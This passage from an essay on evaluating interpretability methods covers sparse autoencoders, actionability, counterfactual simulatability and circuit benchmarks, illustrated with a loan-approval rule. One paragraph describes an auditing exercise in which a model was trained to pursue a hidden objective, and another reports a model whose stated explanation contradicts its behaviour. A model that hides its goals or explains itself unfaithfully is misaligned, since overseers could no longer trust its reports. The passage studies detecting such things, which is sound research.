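Several of the same researchers argue in *Position* (2025) that this difference explains the mixed record of SAEs. In detection and steering, the analyst starts with a known concept, such as harmful intent or baseball, whereas in hypothesis generation the analyst is looking for concepts not yet known. They suggest using SAEs to find unknown sources of bias in a model's answers, or unknown patterns in medical text that predict a patient's health. An analyst cannot start this kind of search with a linear probe, because someone must first decide what the probe should detect.

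The distinction fits most of these cases. Analysts who looked for "reasoning" started with that concept and assigned it to whichever features differed most. If they had asked what those features detected, they might have learned how models write out their reasoning, such as how often they use phrases like "I need to figure out". Marks and colleagues did ask this about every feature in their classifier, and used the answers to decide which ones to remove.

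An unknown concept is not enough to give SAEs an advantage, because analysts can also find faults in data with a method that uses fewer resources. SAEs seem to work best when the pattern has a stable cue and the analyst can test the finding separately. Question marks and gendered words meet both conditions, but reasoning and harmful intent are much harder to reduce to a cue.

In a more difficult test in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then challenged teams that did not know the objective to find it. Because the organisers knew the answer, they could tell whether a team had succeeded, which is impossible when someone examines an ordinary model for unknown problems. But teams could also use other methods, such as searching the training data and questioning the model. To measure what SAEs added, the organisers would need to compare teams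 with and without SAEs that had the same access to everything else. Also in 2025, Smith and colleagues called the usefulness of SAEs for auditing only "potential".

A search through SAE features can also miss a hidden objective, because the SAE may have failed to learn the relevant concept or may have spread it over many features that look harmless. An auditor could reasonably use the features to decide what to investigate, since the auditor can test each lead and discard the wrong ones, but should not approve a model because no feature looked suspicious.

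## What choosing by actionability or counterfactual fidelity would change

Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom

3a + 2s + 2d ≥ 4

where a is 1 if the applicant is over 30, s is 1 if they have savings, d is 1 if they have gone a year without missing a payment, and each is 0 otherwise. The lender refuses an applicant who has none of the three. It could explain the refusal with "age", with "savings and payments", or with the whole rule. If people read the two short explanations as rules for who gets approved, they predict the following:

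| Over 30 | Savings | No missed payments | Points | Decision | "Age" | "Savings and payments" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 2 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 2 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | approve | refuse (wrong) | approve |
| yes | no | no | 3 | refuse | approve (wrong) | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | approve | approve | refuse (wrong) |
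| yes | no | yes | 5 | approve | approve | refuse (wrong) |
| yes | yes | yes | 7 | approve | approve | approve |

"Age" is the shortest explanation and has the largest weight, so a designer who wanted sparsity would choose it. But the applicant can't get older any faster, and being over 30 would still leave them a point short. "Savings and payments" has two parts, but the applicant can act on it. Each of these explanations predicts six of the eight cases, and only the full rule predicts all eight.

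Although the two explanations score equally, they differ in accuracy for this applicant, who can reach only the first four rows until they turn 31. In those rows, "savings and payments" is always right, while "age" misses the only approval. A designer who measured fidelity over the changes this applicant could make would therefore choose "savings and payments", as would a designer who cared about actionability. A regulator who wanted to know how the lender treats everybody would need all eight rows.

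The weights are misleading too. Any two of the three facts are enough for approval, so age has no more influence on decisions than savings does. The Sparse Explanation Value would rule out "age" because no single change reverses the refusal, but it would rate all three pairs equally, including the two that require the applicant to get older. The rule "you need any two of these three things" predicts every case and is easier to use than the formula. This rule would fail if the lender raised the cutoff to five points, because everyone approved would then have to be over 30. Someone who wants to predict the effect of changing the model, and not just the applicant, still needs the weights.

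### Judging explanations by what people do with them

Orgad and colleagues propose actionability as a standard for research on neural networks. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability research. They grade actionability on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the action is described, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works.

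The same scales apply to a lender's letter. "Build up savings and miss no payments for a year" is much more concrete than "income", and the lender can immediately check that its current model would approve an applicant who did both. It would take longer to find out whether applicants manage to make these changes, and longer still to find out whether they repay.

Orgad and colleagues end with a checklist for researchers:

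1. Choose a specific problem to solve.
2. Decide who will use the findings.
3. State what those people could do with them.
4. Carry out the action and measure its effects.
5. Test it on large models and realistic data.
6. Compare it with ordinary methods, and check that it works in other settings, leaves other abilities intact and makes sense to its audience.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion to the paper, gives an example of the first step. Researchers could ask why a model invents answers to medical questions, instead of setting out to analyse its attention patterns, and use what they learn to make this happen less often. The checklist doesn't include the number of parts in an explanation. An explanation could fail the last step because it is too long for anyone to follow or so short that it leaves out what its audience needs.

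Few researchers seem to work this way. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer criticised the work as not actionable enough. The definition is also hard to meet, because showing that an explanation changed a decision requires knowing what similar people did without it. Albright could make this comparison with the Kentucky judges, but most of the studies of learned features involved no decision-maker.

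Orgad and colleagues don't ask every project to be useful immediately. Their example is a 2021 paper that described part of a language model as a kind of lookup table. The paper recommended no action, but it influenced later methods for correcting facts inside a model.

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, argues for such work more strongly in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a response to Neel Nanda's call for a more "pragmatic" interpretability. In his example, Venetian glassmakers around 1600 were already using their best glass for spectacles, which had an obvious benefit. In 1609 Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope, which the city's senators valued for spotting distant ships. There was no practical reason to point it at the sky, but when Galileo did, he saw moons orbiting Jupiter.

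Galileo's discovery is a good example of one that a test of usefulness would have discouraged. But it is a success story, and we don't hear about the curious people who found nothing. A reader also objected that Galileo was already trying to answer a serious question, whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and Bau agreed and revised the essay. The two sides overlap, too, since Bau and Orgad et al. both praise a study that extracted new chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

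A different objection, from the forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, is that if researchers judge interpretability methods only against simpler methods that take less effort, only the work that wins the comparison will survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda answers that researchers easily fool themselves without an objective task, and that even a true insight may not be useful.

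The supposed "reasoning" features support Nanda's first point, since several groups believed they had found something that later tests did not confirm. But those tests measured what activates the features, not whether the features were useful. So counterfactual fidelity is probably the better standard for research with no known use, because it can show that an explanation is false even when nobody has a practical use in mind.

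### Predicting outputs on changed inputs

The most direct test of counterfactual fidelity is to show someone an explanation, change the input and ask them to predict what the model will do. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 said bacon sandwiches are hard to find in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly is not hard to find.

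Chen and colleagues define an explanation's precision as

(changed inputs on which the reader's prediction is right) / (changed inputs on which the explanation implies a prediction)

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. Precision was unrelated to how sensible people found the explanations, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not improve their precision.

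The denominator leaves out cases that the explanation doesn't cover. If the applicant reads "savings and payments" as a promise of approval for anyone with both, the explanation covers only two of the eight cases and has a precision of 100%. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the changed inputs that an explanation covers. For example, an explanation about all meat is more general than one about pork.

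Precision doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because a reader might have guessed correctly without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement as a share of what was possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the loan example, someone who knows only that the lender refused this applicant might predict refusal every time, which is right in four of the eight cases. Either short explanation raises this to six, removing two of the four errors, a gain of 50%. In the four cases open to the applicant, always predicting refusal is right three times. "Age" doesn't improve on that, while "savings and payments" removes the one error, a gain of 100%.

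Mayne and colleagues asked 18 language models to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted the original models' answers for real cases that differed in one or two input variables. Seeing the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The average share ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

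Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive straight into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was short and clear: it preferred not to take active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to what its explanation had suggested.

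Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For example, a GPT-5 model's explanation might replace a Claude 4.5 model's. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They see the drop as evidence that models know something about themselves. It may be, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could also supply.

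The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to changed questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Language models given the same kind of task improved by 15 to 31 percentage points on average. The two-point gain is weak support for Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people too, and the jump in confidence is worrying. Designers who chose explanations by how ready people felt to act would rate these very highly, despite the small gain in accuracy.

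The result also depended on how the researchers changed the questions. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the researchers changed a word, such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when the change reversed an assumption behind the question. A fidelity score therefore means little unless we know which changes it covers.

In a second study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations with different kinds of parts. Three small language models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage:

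| Explanation | Improvement in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |

One-word and one-sentence explanations are equally sparse if we count parts, but only the sentence helped. Giving three sentences instead of one raised the average improvement from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Longer explanations weren't always better, though, because adding a word to the single sentence made it less helpful.

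Much of the step-by-step reasoning's lead may come from hints about the second answer. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question was when that office was founded. Reasoning from one model also helped predict other models' answers. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2, so it mostly conveyed information about the passage.

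### Swapping internal states

An explanation that predicts a model's outputs may still describe the wrong internal mechanism. To check the mechanism, researchers use interchange interventions, which set a component inside the model to the value it would have had for a different input.

Suppose a neural network has learned the lender's rule, and a researcher thinks that one component holds the points for savings and payments. The researcher can test this in three steps:

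1. Run the network on the applicant who has none of the three things. It refuses.
2. Run it on someone over 30 with savings and a recent missed payment. This person has five points, so it approves.
3. Run the first applicant again, but replace the component's value with its value from the second run.

If the researcher is right, the swap gives the first applicant two points for savings, and the network should still refuse. If it approves, the component represents something else, perhaps the total score. A swap from someone under 30 with savings and no missed payments would be a worse test, because the network should approve under either theory.

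Over many pairs of inputs, x and x′, the score is the share of swaps that turn out as predicted:

(1/n) Σ 1[N(x, with h from x′) = H(x, with v from x′)]

N is the network and h is the component. H is the researcher's proposed explanation, and v is the quantity in it that h is supposed to hold. The term in square brackets is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that uses such swaps to compare methods. One part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests circuits, on tasks such as arithmetic and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. The researchers keep the circuit as it is and replace the other components with their values from a changed input. They then calculate

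f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the changed input. N is the full model, C is the circuit and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, then f is 6/8, or 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the curve with two scores. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between the curve and f = 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the whole model. A circuit with an f of 1.2 does better than the model because it leaves out something that makes the model worse. This improves its first score but worsens its second. A developer looking for the cause of a fault needs the part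 that was left out.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition that used MIB. On the second measure, where lower is better, the best methods scored 0.01 to 0.03 for the two-person task, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The best score on hard science questions was 0.18. Methods that did well with one model did not always do well with another. One new method scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task. Another scored 0.08 or lower in eight combinations of model and task, but 0.45 in the ninth. Only four teams entered, so these results cover few new ideas.

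These scores depend little on circuits small enough to read, because sizes below 5% of the connections make up only a twentieth of the curve. A method whose circuits explained nothing at 2% and everything at 5% would still score about 0.03. To judge whether a short explanation is faithful, readers need the value of f at its size.

The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular concept. The best method in the original comparison was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn which direction in the activations to swap. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons. A researcher who wants to change a known concept and chooses by fidelity would therefore choose distributed alignment search over sparse autoencoders. These results are weaker evidence about searches for unknown concepts, because distributed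 alignment search requires the researcher to specify the concept in advance.

### Problems with the alternatives

Actionability depends on who receives the explanation. An applicant who last missed a payment eleven months ago can reach "a year without missed payments" in a month, while one who missed a payment last week needs almost a year. Someone who turns 31 next month could act on an explanation that cites "age and savings". The lender can't work all of this out from its model, so it would have to ask the applicants.

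Choosing by actionability can also hide the reasons people need to contest a decision. "Savings and payments" is accurate advice, but it omits the fact that an applicant over 30 needs only one of the two. Responsiveness scores would also leave out age, so the lender still has to give its reasons separately from its advice.

An explanation can have perfect fidelity to the model and still mislead people about the world. The full rule predicts every decision this lender makes, but it doesn't show whether savings make anyone more likely to repay. An interchange intervention has the same limit, since it can show how a model uses a fact but not whether the model should use it.

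A complete explanation may also be too long to use. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but hardly anyone could predict its answers from them. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts describes the view that faithful explanations must grow with the systems they explain until they are useless. In the loan example, three yes-or-no variables give eight cases, and thirty would give more than a billion.

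But most people don't need every case. The applicant needs four rows, and "any two of the three" covers all eight in a few words. When a model writes text, a reader usually can't predict the exact words from an explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that news summaries should include the key event. Given an article about the opening of the 2024 Olympics, a reader can expect the summary to mention the ceremony without knowing the wording. That may be enough for an editor who is deciding whether to use the model.

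### Sparsity as a limit

A designer can keep the benefits of short explanations by considering length last:

minimise the number of parts in e, subject to fidelity(e) ≥ t and, for advice, every change in e being possible for this person

Here e is the explanation and t is the lowest acceptable fidelity over the changes that matter. For the applicant, the changes that matter are the first four rows. If t is 100%, "age" fails and "savings and payments" is the shortest explanation that passes. For the regulator, the designer would use all eight rows and drop the condition about what the applicant can change, which leaves "any two of the three" as the explanation.

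This differs from adding a penalty for each part, as RiskSLIM and sparse autoencoders do. Suppose the designer minimises the share of wrong predictions over all eight cases plus a penalty for each fact mentioned. "Any two of the three" makes no errors but incurs three penalties, while "age" is wrong a quarter of the time and incurs one. The designer would therefore choose "age" whenever the penalty is between 1/8 and 1/4. With a minimum fidelity of 100%, the designer can't choose "age", however much they value brevity.

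Sometimes no explanation will satisfy every condition. No single reason on the list is enough for this applicant, so a lender that allows only one should allow a second instead of sending the best one. If the applicant can't save, no advice will work yet, and they should know that.

Somebody still has to choose the threshold t, and 100% will often be unrealistic. A lower threshold may be fine for a preliminary check but dangerous for advice that takes a year to follow. Sometimes the length limit has to be set before the fidelity threshold. A nurse with ten seconds can't use a page of reasons, however accurate, so the designer has to find the most faithful explanation that is short enough. The designer should then measure how often that explanation is wrong and give the nurse a quick way to see the other reasons.
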